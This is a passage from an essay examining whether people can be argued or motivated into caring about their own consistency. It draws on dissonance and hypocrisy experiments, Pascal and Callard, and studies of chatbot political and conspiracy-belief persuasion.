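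The computer later put the two answers side by side and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices, or whether the choices should be the same. Students who thought the choices should be the same could then pick either answer for both situations, or change their minds and leave both answers as they were. When a student's preferences were circular, the computer asked whether she wanted to rank the options, and she could refuse.

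Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the session. They made 22.4% of the possible inconsistent pairs of choices at the start of the first session and 8.4% by the end of the second. Over the same period, circular preferences fell from 38.1% of the possible number to 5.3%. Before making any choices, the students had read about a game-show winner whose preferences among three piles of prizes ran in a circle, and more than half said they could imagine feeling like that. But when they saw circles in their own choices, they ranked the options 73% of the time.

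The students left about half of the inconsistent pairs unchanged each time they saw them. When asked why, they said in 57% of these cases that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices, and in 25% that they liked some of the options equally. Those who revised mostly said they had made a mistake the first time (46%) or that answering the questions had changed what they wanted (38%).

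One kind of inconsistency did not become rarer. In about 14% of possible cases, both at the start and at the end, students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had first turned down a safe one. Perhaps they were comparing what they might win with the safe amount they had given up, much as Allais would expect, but the researchers tested one theory of this sort and it did not fit the data.

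### Pleasing the experimenter

A student who sees two of her conflicting answers side by side may change one because she guesses that the researchers want them to match. Psychologists call this a *demand effect*. It matters here because a person can resolve an inconsistency to please a researcher without being bothered by it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck included opposite rules to test whether participants were selecting whatever the experimenters put in front of them. If they were, they should have selected the opposite rules too, but only about 11% did so in the laboratory. When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they kept the rule and changed their choices 79% of the time, compared with 36% for an opposite rule. Benjamin and colleagues object that a rule in the abstract can look attractive simply because it is neat, and that nothing in the experiment reminded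 people why they might want to break it. People's rejection of absurd rules therefore doesn't show that they would reject a sensible-looking rule for a good reason, as Allais did.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. The students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% for the inconsistent pairs, which shows that people don't change their answers just because someone asks about them. But a student who guessed that the researchers wanted consistent answers would also leave the consistent pairs alone, so the test cannot rule out the most important demand effect, that students made their answers consistent because they thought the researchers wanted it. The researchers also regret telling students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another option in the other, which hints at a mistake.

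Better evidence comes from an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, which Benjamin and colleagues describe. Participants made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. Nobody mentioned a rule or a conflict, so participants had no obvious way to tell what would please the experimenters. A measure of how well their choices fitted the standard theory, where 1 is a perfect fit, rose from 0.676 to 0.761, closing about a quarter of the gap.

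In the Osnabrück experiment, Savage's argument persuaded 53% of the people who read it, and Allais's opposing argument persuaded 36% to choose as he would. If people had simply done what an economist recommended, both arguments should have worked equally well. So the content of the arguments probably mattered, although the two groups had started from different choices and might have differed in other ways.

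How researchers present a rule seems to affect how many people accept it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts experiments that ask people to endorse a rule in the abstract with experiments that confront them with arguments about choices they have made, and notes that both involve some "education" or "preaching". Slovic and Tversky had already recognized that the more an experimenter does to make sure people understand a rule, the more clearly people can see which answer the experimenter hopes for.

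Demand effects probably explain some of the revisions but are unlikely to explain all of them, given Breig and Feldman's result and the large differences between rules within the same experiment.

### Who minds a contradiction

In 1995 the psychologists Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published a questionnaire called the Preference for Consistency scale. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements about wanting their actions to match their beliefs, wanting to appear consistent to others, and wanting other people to be predictable.

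High scorers behaved as social psychology textbooks say people in general do. For example, they were more likely to agree to a large favour if they had already agreed to a small one. Many people were low scorers, and they showed little sign of this. They might be the people who could turn the encyclopaedia salesman away without discomfort.

Someone with a low score may still care about self-consistency. She may enjoy surprising her friends and not mind seeming changeable, but still recheck her sums when two totals disagree. The scale combines a liking for order and a concern for reputation with the disposition to resolve conflicts among one's own attitudes. It also relies on people's descriptions of themselves, so it can't show what they would do about a particular contradiction.

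Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett argued in 1999 that Chinese people tolerate contradictions better than Americans do. In one of their studies, students judged how believable research findings were, seeing either a single finding or two that seemed to contradict each other. Americans who saw both findings were more confident in the more plausible one than Americans who saw it alone. Chinese students who saw both rated them more equally. Peng and Nisbett attributed the difference to Chinese traditions of thought that encourage people to look for some truth on each side.

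Even if the result is right, the Chinese students may still have cared about contradiction. The findings were in tension but not contradictory, so both could have been partly true, and it is reasonable to become less sure of a finding after reading evidence against it. The Americans' response is stranger, since the opposing evidence made them more confident.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating these results. Peng and Nisbett had also reported that Chinese participants were fonder of proverbs containing apparent contradictions. In 2006 Michael Friedman and colleagues found that how poetic a proverb sounded explained people's preferences better. In three experiments published in 2015, Hugo Mercier and colleagues found that Chinese and French participants handled contradictions in much the same way. Some cultural difference may remain, but it seems unsafe to assume that whole populations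 don't mind contradicting themselves.

### Revising a choice and coming to care

Participants who fixed an inconsistency as soon as they saw it probably cared about consistency already. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had even selected the rule before anyone showed them that they had broken it. So the high rates of revision suggest that many people care about consistency, at least in simple cases, but they are not evidence that anyone can be argued into caring.

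We can learn more from the experiments about how common indifference is. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figure of 37% is the most useful, because it counts conflicts in which people kept both a rule they wanted to follow and the choices that broke it. But it is a share of conflicts, not of people, and it includes conflicts that participants were too tired to deal with or did not understand. It could also be too low, since some people may have revised only to please the experimenters. Benjamin and colleagues' survey could hardly have detected an indifferent student. Students could choose from a list of reasons, such as that the situations were different, that they liked the options equally, or that they were confused, but a student who saw the conflict and did not mind it would have had to write that in.

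None of the experiments described here tested the 2009 commenter's first claim. A test would need people who, like the man who kept his bids, admit that two of their attitudes conflict and leave them as they are. The experimenter would give only some of them an argument for repairing conflicts, then present everyone with a fresh conflict some weeks later.

The Cornell students did come back after a few weeks, but they had not heard an argument. In the first session, their average number of circles fell from 1.1 to 0.1. It was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second session and fell to 0.2 by the end. They had repaired the circles the computer showed them and then made new ones. People would behave this way if they cared about consistency but were bad at noticing when they lacked it.

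## Changing motives instead of arguing

The 2009 commenter's second claim was that only "pushing a motivational button" could make someone care about consistency. This is true only if such a push can make an indifferent agent care and nothing else can.

Since the 1950s, psychologists have been trying to influence people through their discomfort about contradicting themselves, so there is plenty of evidence about the effects.

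### The discomfort of a conflict

In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel uncomfortable when two things they think do not fit together. He called this discomfort *dissonance*, and he thought it drives people to reduce it, much as hunger drives them to eat. One of his examples is a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for her. She can feel better in several ways:

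- She can stop smoking.
- She can decide that the evidence against smoking is weak.
- She can tell herself that she would put on weight if she stopped.
- She can avoid reading about the subject.

Either of the first two would make her consistent, but only one would be good for her health. The others leave the conflict in place but make it easier to live with. Later researchers identified more ways to ease the discomfort, such as deciding that the matter is trivial or that one had no choice. So if a persuader made the tenant uneasy about his landlord, he might respond by changing the subject whenever she mentioned the deposit.

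Festinger and James Carlsmith published the best-known early experiment in 1959. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning pegs. The experimenter then paid some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. An interviewer later asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who had told nobody anything averaged −0.45, those paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged +1.35. Festinger's explanation was that $20 is a good reason to tell a small lie and $1 is not, so the students paid $1 could feel better only by deciding that they hadn't lied.

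Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested the role of discomfort in 1974. They gave students a pill that had no effect, then had them write an essay against their own opinion. Students who thought they were free to refuse usually shifted their opinion towards what they had written. Those who had been told that the pill would make them tense did not, apparently because they blamed the pill for their unease. If this is right, people resolve a conflict between what they think and what they do because it feels bad, and they may not resolve it if they have another explanation for the feeling.

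Like the students who blamed the pill for their unease, the tenant leaves his conflict alone, but he feels no unease. Festinger's theory describes what moves people who already dislike conflicts, but it does not explain how a persuader could produce that dislike.

### Essays in favour of higher fees

Psychologists later replaced the payments with a choice. In this *induced-compliance* experiment, students write an essay against their own opinion. The experimenter reminds some of them that they may refuse and just tells the others to write. Students who feel free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and change their opinions more. Many early versions were very small, including one from 1983 that had ten people in each group and found a very large effect.

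*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated that experiment, with some improvements, in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The main analysis included 3,822 of the 4,898 students recruited. In most laboratories the essay was about raising tuition fees, which the students strongly opposed. Two groups had five minutes to write arguments in favour of higher fees, supposedly for a university committee. A third group wrote about other policies the committee might consider.

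| | Free to refuse, wrote for higher fees | Told to write for higher fees | Free to refuse, wrote on other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Average change since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

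Contrary to the prediction, students who felt free to refuse ended up no more favourable to higher fees than students who had been following instructions. As predicted, both groups that argued for higher fees moved about half a point further towards supporting them than the group that wrote about something else. That is a small difference on a nine-point scale, and nearly everyone still opposed the increase.

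The students who wrote against their own opinion also felt more conflicted and uncomfortable, as Festinger would expect. But the discomfort does not seem to have changed their minds. Among students who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable ones were less favourable to higher fees afterwards. Perhaps the students who felt most strongly about fees found the essay most unpleasant and were also the hardest to move. Vaidis and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to settle this.

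Critics replied that the comparison was weak because the students who were told to write still felt fairly free, rating their freedom near the middle of the scale on average. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer et al., 2024) reanalysed the data and found that students who wrote against their own opinion moved towards the position they had defended only if they said they had felt free to refuse.

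Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues answer in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that a student with strong opinions might feel less free to refuse and also be less likely to change their mind, in which case feeling free did not cause the change. They also found nine earlier studies in which the supposedly unfree group had felt even freer, yet psychologists had still counted the results as support for the theory. The replication tested only one kind of experiment, so it doesn't refute Festinger's theory. But it is by far the largest test of that kind, and it leaves little reason to trust the big effects found in smaller tests.

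Ordinary persuasion could also explain the half-point shift. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may find one or two of them good, and so change her mind because of reasons rather than dissonance. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule this out, so one of the standard demonstrations of motivational influence may be partly the result of argument.

### Making people feel like hypocrites

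In the fee experiments the students did something they disagreed with. Elliot Aronson and others developed a procedure in which people say something they fully agree with and then remember that they don't live up to it.

Aronson, Fried and Stone (1991), in *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms*, had college students persuade other people that condoms were important for preventing AIDS, after making them think about the times they had not used one. This made the students more inclined to use condoms in future. In 1994 Jeff Stone, Aronson and colleagues went on to measure behaviour. They assigned 72 sexually active students to four groups:

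- One group recorded a speech on video about safe sex and listed the occasions when they had failed to practise it.
- One group only recorded the speech.
- One group only listed their failures.
- One group only read information about safe sex.

Afterwards, all the participants could spend some of their earnings on cheap condoms, without the experimenter watching. Among those who had both made the speech and listed their failures, 83% bought some, compared with 33% of those who only made the speech, 50% who only listed their failures and 44% who only read the information.

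Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, tried the same thing on women leaving a university swimming pool. Some of the women answered questions that reminded them they sometimes wasted water in the shower, then signed a poster urging others to take shorter showers. They then showered for just over three and a half minutes on average, compared with about five minutes for women who had done neither. Those who had done only one of the two fell in between.

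These experiments were small, but their general finding has held up reasonably well. In *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies and found that the procedure made people more likely both to intend to do what they had recommended and to do it. Too few of the studies had measured discomfort to show whether it caused the effect.

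They also found that reminding people of their failures can be enough without the speech, which suggests that a guilty memory may matter more than the contradiction. But in a later analysis of 35 studies, the procedure had a moderate effect where the experimenters had first made the standard very clear, and little or none where they hadn't. If the memory alone explained the effect, how clear the standard was should have made less difference.

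It is less clear how long the change lasts. In two later experiments on condom use, students were still more motivated to use condoms a month after the procedure than students who hadn't gone through it, but they did not use them more often.

In a further experiment in 1997, Stone and colleagues put students through the hypocrisy procedure about condoms. Some students could then only donate to a project for homeless people, and 83% did. Others could either donate or buy condoms, and 78% bought condoms while 13% donated. So people will repair their opinion of themselves with an unrelated good deed if nothing else is available, but most prefer to correct the hypocrisy itself.

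That preference looks like a concern for consistency, and the students had it before the procedure began. They also already believed in safe sex, and presumably disliked thinking of themselves as hypocrites. The procedure made them notice a conflict that would have bothered them earlier if they had noticed it. Nobody has tested the procedure on people selected because they don't mind contradictions.

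### Students who ranked freedom above equality

Milton Rokeach, a psychologist at Michigan State University, objected that these methods create a conflict in the laboratory. He thought most people's values already conflict in ways they have never noticed, and that a psychologist only has to point this out. Starting in 1966, he tried this with students at the university.

Students put 18 values, such as freedom, happiness and a world at peace, in order of importance. They then saw how other students had ranked them. Freedom came first on average and equality eleventh. Rokeach's materials suggested that this meant students cared about their own freedom more than other people's. Then came a table of how students with different views of civil rights had ranked the two values:

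| | Rank of freedom | Rank of equality |
|---|---|---|
| Had taken part in civil rights demonstrations | 6 | 5 |
| Sympathetic, but had not taken part | 1 | 11 |
| Not sympathetic | 2 | 17 |

The materials prompted students to consider whether opponents of civil rights cared about no one's freedom but their own. Each student could compare the table with his own list, and many must have found themselves in the second or third row.

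After this one session, students ranked both values higher and became more favourable to civil rights, and the differences were still measurable up to 17 months later. They were also more likely than the other students to respond when the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, later invited them by letter to join. Changes that last this long are very unusual in persuasion research. If Rokeach was right about the cause, a conflict among one's own values can be a powerful motive once someone points it out.

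A master's student in his department soon gave a reason to doubt that inconsistency was the cause. If it was, the student reasoned, the method should work with other values too. He found that attitudes to labour unions were related in much the same way to how students ranked happiness and equality, but a version of the materials built around this changed nothing. When he kept civil rights and replaced only freedom with happiness, students did come to value equality more, though over six weeks they became no more favourable to civil rights. He concluded that the original materials worked by making students feel selfish, which can bother people who don't mind being inconsistent.

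In *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, McLellan (1974), working with Rokeach, tested the effects of different parts of the procedure. He gave 300 students either no treatment or one of four versions, which differed in whether they showed students their own rankings, showed them other students' rankings, and explained what the rankings meant. Four weeks later, two versions, one without the other students' rankings and one without the explanation, had not significantly changed how students ranked freedom or equality. Each group had only about 60 students, so he could have missed a small effect.

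McLellan thought students needed the explanation because they would otherwise avoid facing the inconsistency. They may also have been copying people they wanted to resemble, or believing what the experimenter said a decent person values. On any of these readings, seeing the two rankings side by side was not enough.

Rokeach similarly held that dissonance arises when a person's behaviour makes him dissatisfied with himself, not whenever two of his beliefs clash. Someone who sees himself as fair will be dissatisfied with himself when he learns that he ranks equality near the bottom of his list of values. The tenant might be moved in the same way if his contradictory beliefs about the landlord had led him to treat a flatmate unfairly, but he would be moved by his concern for fairness, not by the contradiction itself.

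### Whether a push can create the concern

In all these experiments, people already wanted something the experimenter could use, whether to avoid contradicting themselves, to avoid hypocrisy or to think well of themselves. The experiments are therefore poor evidence for the commenter's view. They show that an intervention can influence people who already have the motive it relies on, but the indifferent agent by definition lacks the most obvious of these motives, the wish to avoid contradicting itself.

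A persuader could still use the tenant's other motives. She might pay him £5 for every contradiction he resolves. He would probably resolve some, but he might stop when the payments did, and he would have an incentive to contradict himself more often.

Rewards can also weaken an existing interest. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing. A week or two later these children chose to draw for about 9% of their free time, compared with about 17% for children who had received nothing. All the children already liked drawing, whereas the tenant has no interest in consistency to lose, so a reward would be less of a risk. But the result is a reason not to assume that whatever gets people to do something will also make them care about it.

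Perhaps praise, ridicule and reward create the concern in childhood. Most adults mind contradicting themselves to some extent, and an argument is unlikely to be the reason. But children might come to mind contradictions just because false beliefs keep causing them trouble, or because the disposition develops with age, as Davidson's followers might expect. None of the experiments here shows which explanation is right. So the evidence that praise, ridicule or reward can make an indifferent adult care is about as weak as the evidence that arguments can.

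A trial published in 1999 compared the two approaches. It gave young people at risk of sexually transmitted infections a motivational programme, a cognitive one or neither. The motivational programme reduced risky behaviour the most over the next two months. That is some reason to prefer the motivational approach when both are available, but the result is an average among people who already had reason to worry about infection, and it doesn't show that the cognitive approach can't work.

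### Pascal's advice

Festinger noticed a problem for both kinds of persuader. In *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change* (1964), he reported that psychologists had studied at length how to change opinions but had hardly ever checked whether people then behaved differently. The few studies he found gave no sign that they did. He suggested that opinion change produced by a persuasive message is unstable and will fade unless the person's circumstances or behaviour change to support it.

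The French mathematician Blaise Pascal had applied a similar idea three centuries earlier. In his wager, he argued that it is in anyone's interest to believe in God. If God exists, a believer gains infinite happiness, and if not, she loses only some finite pleasures. An infinite gain multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so betting on God is worth more, however unlikely it is that God exists.

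Pascal imagines a listener who accepts his argument for believing in God but still can't believe. He says more proofs would be useless to this person. The listener should instead behave like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said, as others who started out in the same state did. Pascal says belief will then follow by habit.

The obvious objection to forming beliefs this way is that taking holy water provides no evidence that God exists, so someone who follows the advice will end up believing for a reason unrelated to whether the belief is true. Pascal's listener seems to sense this, since he says he is afraid the method will dull his mind.

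The complaint has much less force if the aim is to care about consistency. Suppose the risk to his deposits has convinced the tenant that he should look into any conflict he notices, but he still doesn't care when he notices one. On Pascal's model, he should stop collecting arguments and start practising. Each evening he writes down two things he has said that don't fit together, and finds out which is wrong. This doesn't require him to believe anything without evidence. He gives up opinions only because of what he finds out, and if the practice affects his mind at all, it will sharpen it.

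It would also give him what he lacks, since someone with a settled habit of repairing the conflicts he notices does care about consistency.

Habits do form this way, though slowly. In a 2010 study, Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to repeat a simple action every day, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast. Among the 39 whose progress fitted the researchers' model well, the action took a median of 66 days to become about as automatic as it would get, with individual estimates ranging from 18 to 254 days. Checking one's opinions would presumably take longer to become a habit, because it is harder than drinking water and has no fixed time of day.

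It is hard to keep going until then, because the tenant loses almost nothing by skipping the exercise on any particular evening, and he has no dislike of contradictions to get him started. He may need an incentive, such as a friend who will charge him £5 for every evening he misses. This is a motivational push, but he has chosen it himself, for a reason he understands. He also knows better than an outsider what he finds annoying.

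John Stuart Mill thought that people often come to want for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. Money was his main example, and he thought the same happens with virtue. If he was right, the tenant's habit might outlast his money troubles. A man who has learned to be bothered by contradictions will still be bothered by them if a stranger offers to pay him for incoherent credences, although he might take the money and feel uneasy about it.

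### Working towards a value one cannot yet see

The tenant who follows Pascal knows he wants to stop losing deposits, but some people set out to acquire a value without being able to say what is good about it. The American philosopher Agnes Callard discusses them in *Aspiration* (2018). Her main example is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. Because the student doesn't appreciate it yet, she can't be going for the sake of what a music lover hears. She might get herself through a long symphony by picturing herself as a cultured person, or by promising herself chocolate.

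Callard thinks the student wants more from the class than chocolate. If chocolate were all she wanted, getting it would satisfy her, but she would feel that the class had failed if she finished it still bored by music. She is acting on what Callard calls a *proleptic* reason, from a Greek word for anticipation. Such a reason combines something that already attracts her with the value she hopes to understand later, of which she has only a vague idea so far. She knows that her present reason is inadequate, and she expects to replace it with a better one.

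Someone could learn to care about consistency gradually. Suppose a first-year mathematics student corrects the contradictions in her proofs because the marker takes off points for them. She notices that her tutor is bothered by a gap that would never lose anyone a mark, and she suspects that he sees something in a proof that she doesn't. She starts looking for gaps before he finds them, at first to impress him. By her third year, a flaw in a proof keeps her awake. She chose each step for reasons she had at the time, but she was not argued into caring, in the sense of accepting a conclusion and caring from then on.

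Whether her concern would spread beyond proofs is another matter, as the laureates with two sets of standards show.

Galen Strawson's well-known argument that people cannot make themselves who they are applies to Callard's learner. If her new value follows from values she already had, she has only worked out what she wanted all along. If it does not, nothing she valued beforehand supported it, and her acquiring it looks like an accident.

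Callard replies that we should understand the learner in terms of the person she is trying to become. The learner's early efforts are poor attempts to see what that person sees, and her later understanding makes sense of them. Similarly, a student's first clumsy sentences in French make sense as attempts at the French she will speak one day.

This is persuasive about people who succeed, but it may also justify cases it shouldn't. A recruit to a cult also trusts people who claim to see what he can't, works hard to see it too, and later pities his old self. If what he learns to value is worthless, his later view doesn't show that his first steps were reasonable. So whether a learner is gaining an insight depends on whether what he is learning to value has any worth.

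If Kolodny is right, someone who learns to value coherence for its own sake has acquired a fetish, however sincerely she did so. But if Kiesewetter is right, she has gained something valuable, because she now sees each conflict as a sign that she has misjudged some of her evidence.

A follower of Williams might say that proleptic reasons are unnecessary. The mathematics student already wants to be good at mathematics, and her tutor's success is ordinary evidence that paying attention to gaps will help. Sound deliberation could lead her from that desire to the practice. This account fits her first year well but is less convincing for someone who takes up a pursuit with only a hunch that it matters. The persuader needn't settle the dispute, because both sides agree that the student acted reasonably.

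Callard's route requires the learner to suspect that he is missing something. The tenant who shrugs has no such suspicion, and the man who kept his bids didn't seem to have one either. A persuader might create that suspicion by introducing the tenant to someone he admires who minds contradictions and benefits from doing so. The tenant's admiration is not an argument, but it has some rational basis if the person is good at what the tenant wants to be good at.

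### What "only" would have to mean

The commenter's claim is defensible if it means that a person comes to care about consistency only if some motive or disposition she already has plays a part. But Stroud and Blackburn argued that this is true of all persuasion, so it puts no special limit on argument.

The claim is more interesting if it means that reasons can play no part in the change. The tenant who takes up the evening exercise is a counterexample, if such people exist. An argument convinced him that checking would benefit him, he acted on it, and he came to care about consistency through habit. No experiment has followed people like him, so we can say only that people are known to take each of these steps. They accept arguments about what they stand to lose, choose to practise things, and form habits by practising.

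"Only" may well be justified for an agent indifferent to every kind of incoherence. He would accept that practice would help him and want the benefit, but still not practise. Reward and punishment might train him, as they train animals that have never considered a reason. But his wants would then have to reliably govern his behaviour, which is most of what he would need to act on an instrumental reason.

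We still need to ask whether the tenant has been *rationally* persuaded. Suppose the same argument had convinced him that he should mind contradictions, and he had therefore taken a pill that made him mind them. He would have been rationally persuaded to take the pill, but it would be odd to say that anyone had persuaded him to mind contradictions, because the pill would have worked equally well if he had swallowed it by mistake.

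The evening exercise is a little like the pill, because a friend could have trained the same habit into him with biscuits. But the exercise takes months, and each evening he can reconsider whether it is worth continuing. It also keeps giving him new evidence. If he finds mistakes behind the conflicts he looks into, including one that would have cost him another deposit, he learns that the argument was right, and if he never finds any, he can stop.

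If he still checks his opinions a year later, partly because he has seen what checking turns up, it seems fair to say that reasons persuaded him, with help from habit. If he checks them only because he can't stop, and would continue even after learning that the argument was bad, then reasons persuaded him to start but only habit keeps him checking.

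## How detailed a model of the mind influence requires

The 2009 commenter's third claim was that an outsider without a very detailed model of someone's mind can only try things at random. Most persuaders lack such a model but know something about the person. A persuader may never have met the tenant, but she knows that he is human, that he rents a flat, and that most people dislike losing money. The commenter is wrong if knowledge like this lets her do clearly better than chance, or if random attempts would work well enough.

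### What the model would have to contain

A persuader who wants the tenant to care about consistency has to predict how he will respond to her. Her model of him would need to cover at least four things:

- What he values. A warning about his next deposit will not move him if he has just inherited a fortune.
- Which conflicts he notices. He spotted the two departure times for his train without help, but he may have other conflicting beliefs that he has never compared.
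- What he does when he notices one. He might look up the facts, invent an excuse, change the subject or shrug, and he might treat trains and landlords differently.
- What makes a change last. He might check his opinions for a week to please her and stop as soon as she leaves.

She doesn't need to know how his brain works for any of this. She can ask him what he values, and in an hour of conversation she can learn which conflicts he notices and what he does about them. Finding out what makes a change last is harder, because she would have to watch him for months, and he may not know the answer himself.

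A very detailed model can also leave all of this out. An advertiser might know the tenant's age, his income and everything he bought last year without knowing how he responds to a contradiction.

### Twenty appeals and three tries

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the claim about flailing depends on. A persuader has 20 possible appeals, such as a warning about money, praise, ridicule, or a bet with a friend. She has no idea which of them would work on the tenant, so she picks some at random and tries each one once. Her chance of hitting on at least one that works is:

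| Appeals that would work on him | Chance with three tries | Chance with ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 28% | 76% |
| 5 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% |

If five appeals would work, for example, the chance that three tries all fail is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18, or about 40%, so she succeeds about 60% of the time.

With three tries, flailing has a 15% chance of success if only one appeal works, which is poor, but a 60% chance if five do, which is quite good. A little knowledge also helps a lot. If she can rule out ten of the useless appeals, those chances rise to 30% and 92%. But if nothing would work on him, she could learn from even a perfect model only that she should give up. The commenter therefore has to assume that effective appeals exist but are rare, and gave no evidence for this.

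The illustration also assumes that a failed appeal doesn't affect the next one. In practice, a man who has just been ridiculed may stop listening. But she can also learn from her failures. If a warning about losing £50 doesn't persuade him, she can skip one about losing £40.

She also probably did not choose her appeals at random. If the same five work on most people, she may have learned this by trying them on others.

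### Persuaders who know nothing about the listener

Experiments with chatbots come close to testing the claim, because researchers can control what information the persuader has. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to chatbots that tried to change their minds about political issues. In each conversation, the chatbot followed one of eight randomly chosen strategies, such as telling stories, giving facts, or framing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values.

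On a 100-point scale of agreement, the average version moved people 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training, strategy and personal information would have moved them 15.9 points. Knowing what works was therefore valuable, but an average choice achieved more than half the estimated effect of the best combination.

The researchers took the eight strategies from existing work on persuasion, so they weren't flailing in the commenter's sense. They had a rough model of people in general and had already left out many hopeless approaches.

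The study also tested whether a model of the individual makes a chatbot more persuasive. Some chatbots received the participant's opinion and their explanation of it. Others were trained to use this information along with nine further facts, such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point. By comparison, telling the chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect about 2.3 points larger than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

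The comparison probably understates the value of knowing the listener, since every chatbot could read the participant's replies. The same researchers found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from responding to what people say, though a conversation also contains more material.

An earlier result seemed to favour personal information more strongly. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates with each other or with GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers then compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no such facts:

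| Opponent | Odds of the participant agreeing more with the opponent's side | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the facts | 81% higher | 26% to 161% higher |
| GPT-4 without the facts | 22% higher | 16% lower to 77% higher |
| Human with the facts | 16% lower | 42% lower to 23% higher |

Only the first difference is too large to attribute to chance. But to find out whether the facts helped GPT-4, we have to compare its results with and without them. The original article reported that this difference was also statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced that result to a calculation error. According to the corrected figures, the facts raised the odds by 49%, with a range from 3% lower to 128% higher. The experiment was too small to tell whether the facts made no difference or a large one. The much larger UK experiments suggest that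 the benefit is usually small.

Six demographic facts also reveal very little about what a person values, and nothing about how he deals with conflicts. So the result doesn't rule out that a *good* model of a person would help a great deal.

### Saying more instead of knowing more

Chatbots have moved people's political opinions more than experienced human persuaders have, although one might expect the humans to have a better feel for people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and prepared for them, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The chatbots all used the same general strategy of providing information, and they moved opinions 4.6 points more than the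 debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

The chatbots do not seem to have won by understanding their listeners better. They wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the chatbots write at human length and speed, they no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. Across the kinds of persuader, the average number of checkable claims per conversation very closely predicted the size of the persuasive effect.

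Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons. Each claim may persuade the listener a little more, a long list may look like a strong case, or a persuader who makes more claims may be more likely to include one that suits the listener. The third would work like the extra tries in the table. If one appeal out of 20 works, going from three tries to ten raises the chance of success from 15% to 50%, even though the persuader still doesn't know which appeal works. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is correct.

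The human persuaders reported that in most of their conversations they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, so these reports don't suggest that the persuaders lost by neglecting the listener. However, they chose their own approach each time, which makes this weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned strategies.

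A persuader also needs to know what makes a change last, and the chatbots were less successful at producing lasting change. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of one chatbot's effect remained after a month. Most of these changes evidently fade unless something sustains them, as Festinger suspected in 1964.

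### Answering the reasons a believer gives

Belief in conspiracy theories is a harder test, because many psychologists think it meets needs such as certainty or control. If so, evidence should have little effect, and a persuader would have to find the need behind each person's belief. The commenter similarly thinks that only a motivational push could work.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo was given this description and argued against their evidence for about eight minutes, while a control group of believers talked to it about something unrelated. In the original analysis, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group on a 100-point scale in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second.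 Even among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, it fell by about six points more. In the first experiment, the effect had not measurably faded after two months.

The exact figures need some caution. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reported that the journal *Science* published a notice of concern because the researchers had not screened participants as the article described. In corrected data released in September 2026, Costello and colleagues reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months.

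Later experiments suggest that the result doesn't depend on one particular set-up. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 participants, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended the finding to beliefs deeply tied to religious and ethnic identity.

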